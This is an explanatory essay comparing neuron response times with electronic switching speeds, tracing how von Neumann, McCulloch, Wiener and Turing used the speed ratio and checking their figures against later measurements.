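# Neuron speed against switching speed: the comparisons from von Neumann onward and how they held up

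## What is compared when a neuron is set beside a switch

Comparisons of neuron speed with switching speed compare the time a nerve cell needs to act with the time an electronic part needs to change state. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped develop the design that most computers still follow, made such comparisons from 1945 onward, and writers on brains and machines have repeated them with each new generation of hardware. The electronic part is always faster, by a factor that has grown from roughly a thousand in the 1940s to many millions. Von Neumann inferred that a brain with such slow parts must do much of its work in parallel. Later writers inferred that a mind running on electronic hardware could think a million times faster than a person. The ratio behind both inferences depends heavily on which times one picks for the neuron and the machine.

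### How a neuron fires and recovers

The voltage inside a resting neuron is about 60 millivolts lower than in the fluid around it, according to the medical reference work StatPearls (2026). Signals from other neurons arrive at synapses, the junctions between cells. At most synapses, an incoming signal releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane and lets charged atoms through. Some inputs raise the voltage and others lower it, and the cell in effect adds them up. If the total crosses a threshold, sodium channels open, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises to about +40 millivolts. Potassium then flows out and brings the voltage down to slightly below its resting level. This pulse, called a spike, lasts about a millisecond. It travels down the axon, the cell's long output fiber, to the synapses at the far end.

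A neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike because its sodium channels shut and cannot reopen until they reset. According to PhysiologyWeb's *Neuronal Action Potential*, no stimulus can produce a second spike for 1 to 2 milliseconds. After that, a stronger stimulus than usual can fire the cell, and full recovery takes about 3 to 4 milliseconds. Some neurons need much longer because their voltage stays below its resting level for up to 15 milliseconds. Von Neumann preferred this recovery time as a measure of neuron speed.

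Other writers have used the synaptic delay, which runs from the arrival of a signal at a neuron to the start of that neuron's own spike. Physiologists in the 1940s put it at a little over half a millisecond. Later physiologists usually use the term only for the time taken to cross the synapse. Sabatini and Regehr (1996), in *Timing of neurotransmission at fast synapses in the mammalian brain*, found that at synapses in the rat cerebellum, at body temperature, the receiving cell began to respond 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the incoming spike started. Before the receiving cell can spike, the voltage change still has to spread along the dendrites, the cell's branched input fibers, to the place where spikes begin. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* treats this dendritic time as a separate delay, which varies with the length and electrical properties of the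 branch.

The delay also changes with use. Boudkkazi and Debanne (2024), in *Enhanced Release Probability without Changes in Synaptic Delay during Analogue–Digital Facilitation*, report that it shifts by about 0.5 to 1 millisecond as a synapse grows stronger or weaker. In their slices of rat cortex, directly connected cells responded roughly 1 to 5 milliseconds after the sending cell's spike, including travel time along the axon. Half a millisecond is therefore reasonable for a fast connection, but a cortical neuron may well take several times as long.

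### Peak and average firing rates

The remaining choice is the average interval between spikes, which is one second divided by the firing rate. This gives the widest range of figures, because a neuron's peak rate is far higher than its average rate.

The best human data on peak firing rates come from tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, injected current into 92 fast-spiking cells, a type of inhibitory neuron with unusually brief spikes, and raised the current until the spikes began to shrink. Over half a second, the cells fired at an average of 338 spikes per second. The shortest gaps between two spikes corresponded to 453 per second on average, and to 856 in the fastest cell. These are specialized neurons driven artificially,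 so the rates are what cortical tissue can reach when strongly stimulated. They fit the ceiling of 250 to 1,000 spikes per second that AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) calculated from recovery times.

Neurons ordinarily fire far more slowly. Jourahmad, Mathura and colleagues recorded 357 neurons in 19 awake, resting patients for *Human neuronal firing varies with the frequency of local field potential oscillations* (2026). Average rates ranged from 0.83 spikes per second in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, to 3.03 in the posterior cingulate cortex, deep in the middle of the brain.

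Even these figures may be too high for the typical cell. Levenstein and Okun (2022) explain in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* that experimenters traditionally advanced a metal electrode through the cortex until they met a cell that was spiking vigorously, which favored the minority of cells that fire often. Any method that identifies neurons by their spikes will tend to miss those that rarely fire.

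Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated how many spikes the cortex can sustain from its energy supply rather than from electrode recordings. He converted the cortex's glucose consumption into molecules of ATP, which cells use for energy. About half of that energy pumps ions across membranes, and most of the pumping maintains resting voltages. That leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for spikes. Each spike uses about 2.2 × 10⁹ of them, and the human cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so the sustainable average is 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one spike every six seconds. When Lennie set all his assumptions to favor low energy use per spike, the average rose only to 0.94 spikes per second.

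Lennie's estimate is indirect and well below most of the recordings. AI Impacts drew on it to estimate that the average human neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times per second. One spike per second is a reasonable round figure, though the true average could be several times higher or lower. The peak rate in the surgical tissue is over a hundred times the highest resting average in the patients and about two thousand times Lennie's estimate.

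A neuron can fire again sooner than the average interval between its spikes suggests. Lennie notes that single neurons in monkeys performing a task can briefly reach 100 spikes per second, but the brain lacks the energy for many to do so at once. He estimates that about one cortical neuron in 312 can send a strong signal (ten spikes in a fifth of a second) at any moment. Synaptic delay and recovery time are therefore closer to how fast a neuron can act than the average interval, which measures how often the brain uses it.

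### How a switching element changes state

A switching element is a part that changes between two states when signalled and can drive other such parts. In a relay, current through a coil creates a magnet that pulls a metal arm against a contact, closing a second circuit. Because the arm has to move, a relay takes milliseconds to switch, about as long as a neuron. A vacuum tube has no moving parts. A heated wire gives off electrons, and a small voltage on a grid in their path lets them through or blocks them. Tubes in the computers of the 1940s switched in about a microsecond. A transistor does the same job in solid material, using the voltage on one terminal to control whether a thin channel between two others conducts.

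One transistor's switching time is too short to measure easily, so engineers connect an odd number of inverters, small circuits whose output is always the opposite of their input, in a closed loop and time that. Because the number is odd, the loop can never settle, and a change of state runs round it for as long as the power is on. If this ring oscillator has N inverters and runs at frequency f, the delay of one inverter is 1/(2Nf). *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of experimental transistors made from sheets a few atoms thick, cites a three-inverter ring that reached 91.5 million cycles per second. That is about 1.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per inverter, in laboratory materials at an early stage. Inverters in commercial silicon take around ten picoseconds (trillionths of a second) or less.

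A whole chip runs more slowly than its transistors. A clock signal keeps its parts in step. Between ticks, a signal may have to pass through a long chain of switching elements, and the clock step must be long enough for the slowest chain. A processor running at four billion steps per second has a step of 0.25 nanoseconds, about 25 times the delay of a ten-picosecond inverter. An addition typically takes one step, while a multiplication takes three to five, or about a nanosecond.

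### One neuron, many ratios

The component speed ratio is the time chosen for the neuron divided by the time chosen for the switching element, so the same neuron and switch can give very different ratios. Compared with an element that switches in one nanosecond, a neuron is 500,000 times slower if the time chosen is a synaptic delay of half a millisecond, 5 million times slower if it is a recovery time of 5 milliseconds, and a billion times slower if it is the average interval between spikes at one spike per second.

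The choice on the machine's side matters about as much. With present-day silicon the ratios come out as follows:

| Neuron's time | One element switches (10 picoseconds) | One clock step (0.25 nanoseconds) | One multiplication (1 nanosecond) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synaptic delay, 0.5 milliseconds | 50 million | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Recovery time, 5 milliseconds | 500 million | 20 million | 5 million |
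| Average interval, 1 second | 100 billion | 4 billion | 1 billion |

The largest ratio is 200,000 times the smallest. Dividing the average interval between spikes by the switching time of a single transistor gives a dramatic number but is hard to defend, because it compares how often a neuron happens to fire with how fast a transistor can switch. Most transistors in a chip are also idle on most clock steps.

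### Serial and parallel work

Work is serial when each step has to wait for the one before, and parallel when many steps can go on at the same time. Suppose one machine has a single adder that takes a nanosecond per addition, and another has half a million adders that each take a millisecond, so its components are a million times slower. The fast machine sums about a million numbers in a millisecond. The slow machine adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, which takes twenty rounds, or 20 milliseconds, so it is only twenty times slower. But if the task is a million steps that each need the result of the last, the slow machine can use only one adder at a time. The fast machine still finishes in a millisecond, and the slow one takes about 17 minutes.

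A system's throughput is the total number of operations it performs per second, however many run at once. Its latency is the time from the start of one task to its result. The slow machine's peak throughput is half a billion additions per second, half that of the fast machine, even though its latency for a single addition is a million times as long.

Latency and throughput also vary separately on real chips. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) timed an instruction that multiplies two small blocks of numbers on one of Nvidia's AI chips. Across number formats of different precision, latency ranged only from 11.2 to 12.6 clock steps, while throughput rose more than eightfold, from about 480 trillion to about 3,900 trillion operations per second. At a clock rate of around two billion steps per second, a dozen steps take about six nanoseconds, so even at the lowest throughput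 the chip must have nearly three million operations under way at once.

Popular versions of the comparison often mix the two measures. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo compares a personal computer's 10 billion additions per second with the brain's thousand basic operations per second, and calls the brain 10 million times slower. The computer's figure is a throughput, while the brain's is the top speed of one neuron. No processor has a clock rate of 10 billion steps per second, so the computer must perform several additions in each step. Even Lennie's low estimate of cortical activity gives the brain a throughput of about three billion spikes per second.

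Luo argues that parallel work makes up for slow neurons, and he illustrates this with tennis. A professional can return a serve of 160 miles per hour within a few hundred milliseconds. Many cells in the retina respond to the ball together, and after two or three synapses the eye has extracted its position, direction and speed. If each neuron in the chain from eye to arm takes about five milliseconds, about sixty can act in succession in 300 milliseconds, and fewer once we allow for the time signals take to travel and the arm takes to move. Sixty steps is very short for a computer program, so most of the work has to happen in parallel. Parallel wiring also improves accuracy. A single neuron's signal is accurate to perhaps one part in a hundred, and Nautilus gives the standard statistical result that a cell averaging a hundred independent inputs of that quality can reach one part in a thousand.

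We cannot tell from the ratio of component speeds how much of human thinking resembles the sum, which many slow parts can share, and how much resembles the chain of a million dependent steps. Yet von Neumann and the writers after him all used the ratio to draw conclusions about whole brains or minds. For each of them, the question is what the speed of a mind's parts implies about the whole mind.

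## Von Neumann's first comparisons, 1945 to 1949

Von Neumann compared the neuron with the vacuum tube in a computer design report in 1945, a talk to brain scientists in 1948 and a series of lectures in 1949. Each time he found the tube at least a thousand times faster. He mentioned this only in passing in 1945. In 1948 and 1949 he also considered the number of parts, their size and their energy use, and concluded that the brain was ahead overall. In 1949 he estimated that the human nervous system outperformed the computers of the day by a factor of about 200.

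### Why fast tubes favored a serial machine

In 1944 von Neumann was looking for computing power for the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos. He learned by chance that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania were building ENIAC, an electronic computer with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, and he became a consultant on its planned successor, EDVAC. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) described the new machine's logic separately from its circuits, using an idealized neuron that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had published two years earlier. Their neuron is either quiet or firing. It fires after a fixed delay if enough excitatory inputs are active at once and no inhibitory input is. Relays and tubes can imitate this behavior, so von Neumann treated all three as switching elements.

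Von Neumann gave the tube a reaction time of a microsecond, the neuron a millisecond (its synaptic delay) and the relay 10 milliseconds or more. A tube was therefore a thousand times faster than a neuron, and a neuron about ten times faster than a relay. He called the neuron's figure "interesting to note" and moved on, because the gap that mattered for the machine's design was between the tube and the relay.

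He showed why by counting the steps in a multiplication. Eight decimal digits, which he thought precise enough for many problems, correspond to about 27 binary digits. Pairing each digit of one number with each digit of the other takes 27 × 27 = 729 steps, and collecting the results roughly doubles that, so he settled on 1,000 to 1,500. If a machine takes these steps one at a time, tubes need 1 to 1.5 milliseconds per multiplication and relays need 10 to 15 seconds. Desk calculators already took 10 seconds, and IBM's standard multipliers took 6. Von Neumann called 10 to 15 seconds an extreme minimum for relays. This is slightly unfair, because the newest relays he mentions reacted in 5 milliseconds and would have halved the time, though that would only have matched the IBM machines. A chain of neurons taking the same steps at a millisecond each would need 1 to 1.5 seconds.

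Designers who used slow parts had to make many of them work at once. In a scheme that von Neumann credits to the computer pioneer Howard Aiken, the machine adds the 27 partial products of a multiplication in pairs and finishes in five rounds. Von Neumann estimated that halving the time would require twice as many adders, and that an all-purpose machine built this way would need more than 10,000 elements.

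Von Neumann saw no need for extra equipment to speed up a machine built with vacuum tubes. The people preparing problems and reading results would already struggle to keep up with a machine that multiplied in a millisecond. More tubes might even slow the machine down, because a circuit with more parts needs wider tolerances and so longer reaction times. He proposed that EDVAC should never perform two operations at once if doing so would significantly increase the number of elements.

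Arthur Burks, who worked on ENIAC and helped plan EDVAC, gives another reason for this choice, besides speed, in his introduction to von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). EDVAC's memory was to consist of mercury-filled tubes in which pulses circulated as sound waves. These tubes delivered their digits one after another, so it was simplest to process them in that order. The team expected EDVAC to need about 3,000 vacuum tubes, a sixth as many as ENIAC, and to run at a million pulses per second, ten times ENIAC's rate. Von Neumann soon relaxed the serial principle, which fast components allowed but did not require. His next machine, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, used a memory that gave immediate access to any position, and it processed all 40 binary digits of a number in parallel.

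### From synaptic delay to recovery time

*The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which von Neumann presented at the Hixon Symposium on brain and behavior in Pasadena in September 1948, gives both a response time and a recovery time for the neuron. A nerve cell responds in perhaps 1/2000 of a second, while a tube in a computer could act about a million times a second, so the tube was 500 times faster on response time alone. But von Neumann argued that the recovery time was the one that mattered. He put it at 1/200 of a second (5 milliseconds) at best, which raises the ratio to 5,000. An online copy of the paper gives the recovery time as 1/2000 of a second too, but this is a misprint, since the ratio of 5,000 requires 1/200.

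Recovery time is a sensible choice for comparing how often each part can be used, because the tube's million actuations per second also count complete cycles. It works less well for measuring how fast a signal passes through a chain of neurons. The second neuron can fire while the first is still recovering, so the chain's latency depends on the synaptic delays. McCulloch, who spoke at the same symposium, allowed a neuron one step per millisecond in *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, which would have brought the ratio back to 1,000.

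Von Neumann then reduced his ratio from 5,000 to 2,000. Engineers who ran tubes at a million steps per second almost never used each tube at every step, so the full rate overstated the tube's working speed. The reduction implies that a tube was in use on about 40 percent of the steps. He made no similar adjustment for the neuron, though neurons are idle far more of the time than tubes.

Von Neumann weighed this advantage in speed against the tube's size and power consumption. A tube took up about a billion times the volume of a nerve cell and gave off about a billion times as much energy. Because it was only somewhat over a thousand times faster, he concluded that it was about a million times less efficient. Dividing a billion by 2,000 gives 500,000, but he was working in round powers of ten.

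Von Neumann's energy ratio of a billion holds up when we check it against whole systems. ENIAC used 150 kilowatts, and he counted about 20,000 switching elements in it, which is 7.5 watts each. If the brain uses 25 watts, his figure from the following year, and has 10 billion neurons, each neuron uses 2.5 billionths of a watt. The ratio between tube and neuron is then 3 billion, so his estimate, if anything, understated the difference.

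His explanation for the difference in size was less accurate. In a tube, the space that controls the current is the gap of about a millimeter between the heated cathode and the grid. Von Neumann thought the equivalent part of a neuron was its membrane, which he said was about a micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) thick or somewhat less. A factor of a thousand in length is a factor of a billion in volume, which matched his estimate. But cell membranes are less than 10 nanometers thick, over a hundred times thinner than he supposed, so the match was partly luck. He gave a better explanation of why engineers could not simply shrink the tube. If vibration brings two closely spaced pieces of metal into contact, they may weld together permanently, whereas a damaged membrane usually repairs itself.

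The talk also gives a reason to doubt that one spike is equivalent to one change of state in a tube, though von Neumann did not apply it to the speed ratio. A nerve that signals pressure fires more often as the pressure rises, for example every 14 milliseconds under low pressure and every 8 under high pressure. This amounts to expressing a number by counting. Distinguishing a million levels this way takes a million pulses, while binary notation needs about 20. At 200 spikes per second, a neuron would take half a second to count to a hundred, but only 35 milliseconds to send the seven binary digits needed for the same accuracy. Counting is safer, however, because losing one pulse out of a million hardly changes the number, while one wrong binary digit can ruin it.

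### What the other speakers objected to

No one in the published discussion of the talk objected to the speed ratio or to the use of recovery time. This is mildly surprising, because one discussant was Rafael Lorente de Nó, the neurophysiologist whose measurements McCulloch had cited to support his millisecond step. He and the others instead questioned whether a computer was a good model of the brain at all.

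The biologist Paul Weiss pointed out that nervous systems keep working after kinds of damage that evolution could not have foreseen, whereas a designer has to anticipate a machine's errors. Von Neumann replied that a designer needs to anticipate errors only in general terms. If a machine works as long as no resistor drifts by more than 10 percent, it will survive any disturbance that stays within that limit, even if no one foresaw the cause. He also described three machines that compare results after every operation and accept the majority result. If each errs once in 10 billion operations, one machine alone would make about a hundred errors in a problem of a trillion operations. The three together would have about one chance in 33 million of getting the same problem wrong.

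The psychologist Karl Lashley thought von Neumann had exaggerated the precision of living things. He said an organism's reactions scatter around an average, so their accuracy is only statistical. A person can roughly estimate the number of books on a shelf at a glance, but takes much longer to count them. McCulloch objected that Vega had calculated logarithms to thirteen places with only about 430 errors. Lashley replied that this work consisted of many separate steps, each of them simple.

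Von Neumann replied to Lashley by explaining why machines need precision. In a calculation with 100 million multiplications, the rounding errors typically add up to about 10,000 times the size of a single error. An answer accurate to one part in ten therefore needs steps accurate to one part in 100,000, and in practice he wanted eight to ten decimal places. A quick estimate does not involve such a long chain of steps. Lashley's bookshelf example makes it hard to infer the speed of thought from the speed of neurons, because the same neurons estimate quickly but count slowly.

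Lorente de Nó objected that he could remember von Neumann's talk and a network of McCulloch–Pitts neurons could not. Von Neumann answered that one could build a memory out of switching elements, but that it would be inefficient and nature probably did not work that way. If he was right, a comparison of switching elements leaves out part of what the brain uses to think.

### The brain ahead by a factor of 200

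Von Neumann compared whole systems in December 1949, when he gave five lectures at the University of Illinois. The recording is lost and the transcript had gaps, so Burks reconstructed much of the text for the 1966 book, using notes taken at the lectures. The wording is uncertain as a result, but the figures for speed and number agree with those in the Hixon talk.

Von Neumann again took 10 billion neurons and a recovery time of 5 milliseconds. The largest computers had 10,000 to 20,000 switching elements, so the nervous system had roughly a million times as many parts, but each part of the machine was about 5,000 times faster. Dividing a million by 5,000, he concluded that the nervous system could do about 200 times as much as the machine in the same time. This comparison of throughput treats doubling the number of parts as equivalent to doubling their speed, as in the 1945 report, where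 doubling the equipment halved the time. He had also gone back to a speed ratio of 5,000. The ratio of 2,000 that he had thought fairer a year earlier would have put the nervous system ahead by a factor of 500.

The brain's lead depends on the machine as well as the ratio. Von Neumann mentions both ENIAC, with 20,000 tubes, and faster machines under construction with perhaps 3,000. Elsewhere in the lectures he supposes that a tube is activated about 100,000 times a second in practice and a neuron about 10 times, which gives a ratio of 10,000. The brain's lead with 10 billion neurons then works out as follows:

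| Tubes in the machine | Tube 1,000 times faster | 2,000 times | 5,000 times | 10,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 3,300 | 1,700 | 670 | 330 |

The brain is ahead in every case. If we replace his 10 spikes per second with the more realistic average of one, the leads in the last column fall to between 5 and 33.

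Von Neumann thought the figure of 200 favored the machine. He argued that making a system *n* times larger increases its abilities by much more than a factor of *n*, because they depend on the relationships between its parts, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. Some tasks are also impossible for a system below some minimum complexity, however long it runs. This second argument is unquantified and hard to test, but it is the stronger of the two because a machine below the minimum cannot compensate by running faster.

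The argument from pairs is weaker. A neuron connects to thousands of others rather than to all 10 billion, so the number of connections grows much more slowly than the square of the number of neurons.

The factor of 200 may also overstate the brain's advantage, because it counts every neuron as doing separate work. McCulloch had told the Hixon Symposium that the nervous system gains certainty by requiring many signals to agree, and that it would be impractical for any machine to run each computation along a hundred parallel paths. If a hundred neurons typically do the work of one reliable element, the brain's advantage falls from 200 to 2.

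Von Neumann's later work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts allows for much more duplication than that. Claude Shannon's *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) reports one of von Neumann's examples, in which 60,000-fold redundancy would let an automaton of the brain's size and speed run for a hundred years with about one error. A brain organized this way would trail the machines of 1949 by a factor of 300. Shannon presents the scheme only as a possible basis for the brain's reliability, and nobody knew how much duplication the brain used.

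Multiplication, the job people wanted the machines for, gave the opposite result. In the first Illinois lecture, von Neumann estimated that a good machine with million-per-second elements would multiply in about a millisecond. It would spend perhaps half its time on other work, such as fetching numbers and determining the next operation, leaving time for about 500 multiplications per second. A person with a desk calculator managed about two per minute. That made the machine 15,000 times faster, and he thought the factor could probably reach 100,000.

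Although the brain was 200 times ahead in total activity, it was thousands of times behind at arithmetic, even with a calculator to help. Von Neumann said of a computing machine that "it is meaningless to ask how fast or how slow it is" without specifying the problems. He was cautious about the brain because no one knew exactly what a human being was doing or had ever seen a switching system with 10 billion parts.

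### Energy per elementary act

In the fourth lecture, von Neumann also calculated how much energy a neuron and a vacuum tube each use for one elementary act, meaning one choice between two alternatives or the transmission of one binary digit. The calculation survives mainly in Burks's summary. Von Neumann divided the brain's 25 watts among 10 billion neurons, each active 10 times a second, and got about 3 × 10⁻³ ergs per act (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). A tube that used 6 watts and acted 100,000 times a second needed 6 × 10² ergs per act, about 200,000 times as much.

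In this calculation he rightly used the neuron's average activity rather than its recovery time, because the brain consumes energy whether or not its neurons fire as often as they can. Using the average makes the result sensitive to the firing rate, which was poorly known. At one spike per second, each act would use ten times as much energy, and the neuron's advantage would fall to about 24,000. Von Neumann expected "amplifying crystals", the newly invented transistors, to replace tubes within a few years, and thought that machines would still be about 10,000 times less efficient than the nervous system.

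He then compared both with the least energy that thermodynamics allows. For a choice among *N* alternatives at absolute temperature *T*, the minimum is *kT* logₑ *N*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ ergs per degree. For two alternatives at 300 degrees, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ ergs. The neuron used 100 billion times this minimum. In powers of ten, the gap between the tube and the neuron was only about half the gap between the neuron and the minimum.

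Von Neumann did not know why nature used so much more energy than physics required, but he suspected that the reason was reliability. He calculated that if a single failure were fatal, a brain with 10 billion neurons, each acting 10 times a second, could last a 60-year lifetime only if its neurons failed less than about once in 2 × 10²⁰ acts. He doubted that neurons were anywhere near that reliable, and concluded that the brain must be able to keep working when some of its parts fail.

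## The thousandfold ratio in McCulloch, Wiener and Turing

Three other writers considered what the speed gap between brains and electronic machines meant. McCulloch, in *The Brain Computing Machine* (1949), wrote that vacuum tubes were about a thousand times faster than neurons but still thought neurons were the better parts. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), gave no ratio but argued that a fast machine gains little if it has to wait for a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), inferred from the thousandfold ratio that computers were probably already fast enough to pass for a person in conversation. Turing's inference is the easiest to test, and it has held up badly.

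### Why McCulloch preferred neurons

McCulloch, writing for electrical engineers, described the brain as a computer with ten billion relays. He wrote the article alone, but it is easy to confuse with *Of Digital Computers Called Brains*, which he wrote with the science writer John Pfeiffer the same year, especially as the solo article sometimes appears under the title *The Brain as a Computing Machine*.

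McCulloch considered nerve cells faster than electromagnetic relays and about as fast as thyratrons, which are gas-filled tubes that cannot switch again until the gas has settled. He considered vacuum tubes about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He put the synaptic delay at half a millisecond, which is 500 times the switching time of a one-microsecond tube. A thousand was a round figure, which he had also used at the Hixon Symposium.

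McCulloch also said that nerve cells sometimes send 200 pulses per second but average nearer 20. He described these rates as between a tenth and a hundredth of the cells' maximum, which implies a ceiling of 2,000 pulses per second, twice the limit he had given at the symposium. He thought a cell was ready to fire again within several tenths of a millisecond, though it could not keep this up without fatigue. Von Neumann's recovery time of 5 milliseconds corresponds to 200 pulses per second, so it matches McCulloch's rate for bursts better than it matches McCulloch's recovery time. At McCulloch's average of 20 pulses per second, a neuron is 50,000 times slower than a tube that acts a million times a second.

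McCulloch still thought computer designers would gladly exchange their best relays for nerve cells, partly because of the price. If a human being cost a million dollars to produce, each nerve cell would cost less than a mill (a tenth of a cent). Nerve cells also use very little energy. The brain warms the pint of blood that flows through it each minute by one degree Fahrenheit, which he correctly calculated as a quarter of a kilocalorie per minute but wrongly converted to 2.4 watts. The correct figure is about 17 watts, much closer to von Neumann's 25.

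McCulloch thought a tube computer with as many relays as the brain would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. At the symposium, he had used the same image for a machine a thousand times smaller, reasoning that 10 million tubes could match 10 billion neurons because tubes were a thousand times faster. At ENIAC's 7.5 watts per switching element, the smaller machine would need 75 megawatts and the larger one 75 gigawatts. The power stations at Niagara today can produce nearly 5 gigawatts, enough for more than sixty of the smaller machines but far too little for the larger one.

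The thousandfold ratio makes a big difference here if one fast tube can take turns doing the work of a thousand slow neurons, which is doubtful. The machine would need somewhere to store the state of each neuron while the tube did the work of the others. A neuron also does more than a tube. McCulloch pointed out that a large nerve cell may have as many as a thousand nerve endings on its body, and that particular combinations of their signals determine whether it fires. A tube would need many extra grids to do the same. He thought engineers could not compete until they could print a tube's parts on plastic, separated by films one molecule thick. He called the electrode layout of the new transistors the most exciting parallel so far.

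His other reason was durability. Nerve cells repair themselves, and most of them last a lifetime. But he thought they malfunctioned more often than the best electromagnetic relays, which failed about once in 10⁹ operations. He believed von Neumann would tolerate one malfunction every four hours in a machine with a few thousand tubes, which meant that each tube could fail only about once in 10¹² operations. Faster parts need lower error rates, because a part that operates a thousand times as often must be a thousand times more reliable per operation to run as long between failures.

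McCulloch counted being "not too fast" as one of the neuron's advantages. He thought the brain held some memories as pulses travelling round closed chains of cells. At half a millisecond per cell, a chain of 200 cells can hold a pattern of pulses that lasts a tenth of a second. A chain of tubes with a delay of one microsecond each would need 100,000 tubes to do the same. Wiener likewise argued that a computer's circulating memory needs a medium in which signals take a long time to travel, which favored sound waves over electric circuits.

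McCulloch's article also estimates the speed of the whole brain. People can distinguish about ten shapes or ten chords per second, so recognizing one takes around a tenth of a second, or 200 synaptic delays. He proposed that a pulse sweeps through the cortex ten times a second, and that on each sweep the cortex works through a shape's possible sizes, or a chord's possible pitches, one after another. If so, even recognizing a face or a tune is partly serial work. He held the idea tentatively, having said at the symposium that such hypotheses were "almost certainly wrong at some point".

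### Wiener on the slowest part

Wiener's fifth chapter compares computing machines with the nervous system but gives no speeds for neurons or tubes. He says only that a neuron fires after a "fairly constant" synaptic delay and that high-vacuum tubes are much faster than gas-filled ones. In the next chapter, he credits electrical machinery with an "enormous advantage in speed" over living organisms, but neither chapter gives the thousandfold ratio. Wiener also put less weight on energy comparisons than McCulloch or von Neumann did. He agreed that no machine came close to the brain's energy efficiency, but he considered energy per operation a poor measure of performance.

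Wiener was more interested in what happens when fast and slow parts work together. In any combined method of computing, as in a chain of chemical reactions, the slowest part roughly sets the pace. People use computers because they are faster than hand methods, so it makes little sense to stop one halfway through to wait for a person's decision. Wiener wanted people involved only at the very beginning and the very end of the calculation.

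Suppose a machine performs 10,000 multiplications at a millisecond each, which takes ten seconds. If it has to wait half a minute at each of ten points while a person checks the results, the job takes 310 seconds. A machine a thousand times faster would still take just over 300 seconds, so the person would hardly notice the improvement. Without the checks, the faster machine would cut the job from ten seconds to a hundredth of a second.

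If nobody is going to intervene during a computation, the machine must have all its instructions in advance, including what to do in every situation that may arise. Wiener concluded that a computer has to be a logical machine as well as an arithmetical one. He also wanted it to convert numbers from decimal to binary only at the start, work entirely in binary, and convert back only at the end. Von Neumann had treated slow human operators as a reason not to make EDVAC any faster, whereas Wiener wanted to remove them from the computation.

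"Slowest" has to mean the part that takes the most time in total. Someone who spends a minute typing in a problem barely delays a machine that then runs for a day, even though each keystroke takes far longer than any of the machine's steps. The principle also assumes that the parts have to wait for one another.

Wiener's description of the body fits the same pattern, although he does not present it as an example. The nerves that regulate the body's internal state often conduct slowly, and the glands and smooth muscles they control are also slow. According to Wiener, few changes in that state do lasting damage within a fraction of a second. Faster nerves would therefore help the body very little. Speech may be a similar case, because faster neurons would not make the mouth move faster. McCulloch estimated that a person's two eyes take in at least 200 million binary digits per millisecond,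 while speech puts out about two.

### Turing's margin of safety

Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

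A machine playing Turing's imitation game has to be only as fast as a person and gains nothing by being faster. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, so a machine pretending to be a man has to hide its speed and accuracy. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100.

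Speed still matters because, as Turing argues earlier in the paper, a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between clearly distinct states, provided that it has enough storage, works fast enough and has the right program. He mentions Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that used only wheels and cards. It would have been about 100 times slower than the computer Turing was using at the University of Manchester, but it was equivalent in principle. Turing still had to estimate how much storage, speed and programming the game would take.

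Turing thought most carefully about storage and programming. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favored the low end and supposed that most of it held visual impressions, so he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹. The Manchester computer stored about 165,000 digits, but he considered 10⁷ practicable with existing techniques. Programming seemed harder, because he produced only about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to write 10⁹ digits, even if they discarded nothing. He therefore suggested writing a program that starts out like a child's mind and learns.

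In a few lines on speed, Turing wrote that the parts of modern machines that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He thought this should provide a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed "arising in many ways", so machines probably did not need to be any faster. A year later he still thought that existing computers might well be fast enough, and that they lacked storage instead.

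Turing's argument works only if the combined losses come to less than a factor of a thousand, but he did not list them or estimate their size. He also compared single parts, ignoring that the brain has billions of them working at the same time. McCulloch had allowed for this when he converted the speed ratio into a requirement for 10 million tubes. The Manchester machine had about 4,000, which is 2,500 times too few by McCulloch's method.

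Turing could have replied that conversation does not need the whole brain. His storage figures suggest that about a tenth of it would be enough, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of 250. To eliminate the shortfall, he would have had to assume that a person can hold a conversation using only 4 million neurons.

### Where the margin went

The thousandfold advantage over neurons did not extend to the Manchester machine's instructions. The machine handled numbers one binary digit at a time, at about ten microseconds per digit, although its tubes could switch faster. An ordinary instruction took about 180 of these steps, or 1.8 milliseconds, which is longer than a neuron's synaptic delay. At that rate the machine carried out about 550 instructions per second. An instruction does more than a spike, since it can add two 40-digit binary numbers, but a computer can play the imitation game only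 by carrying out instructions, so their speed is the relevant comparison.

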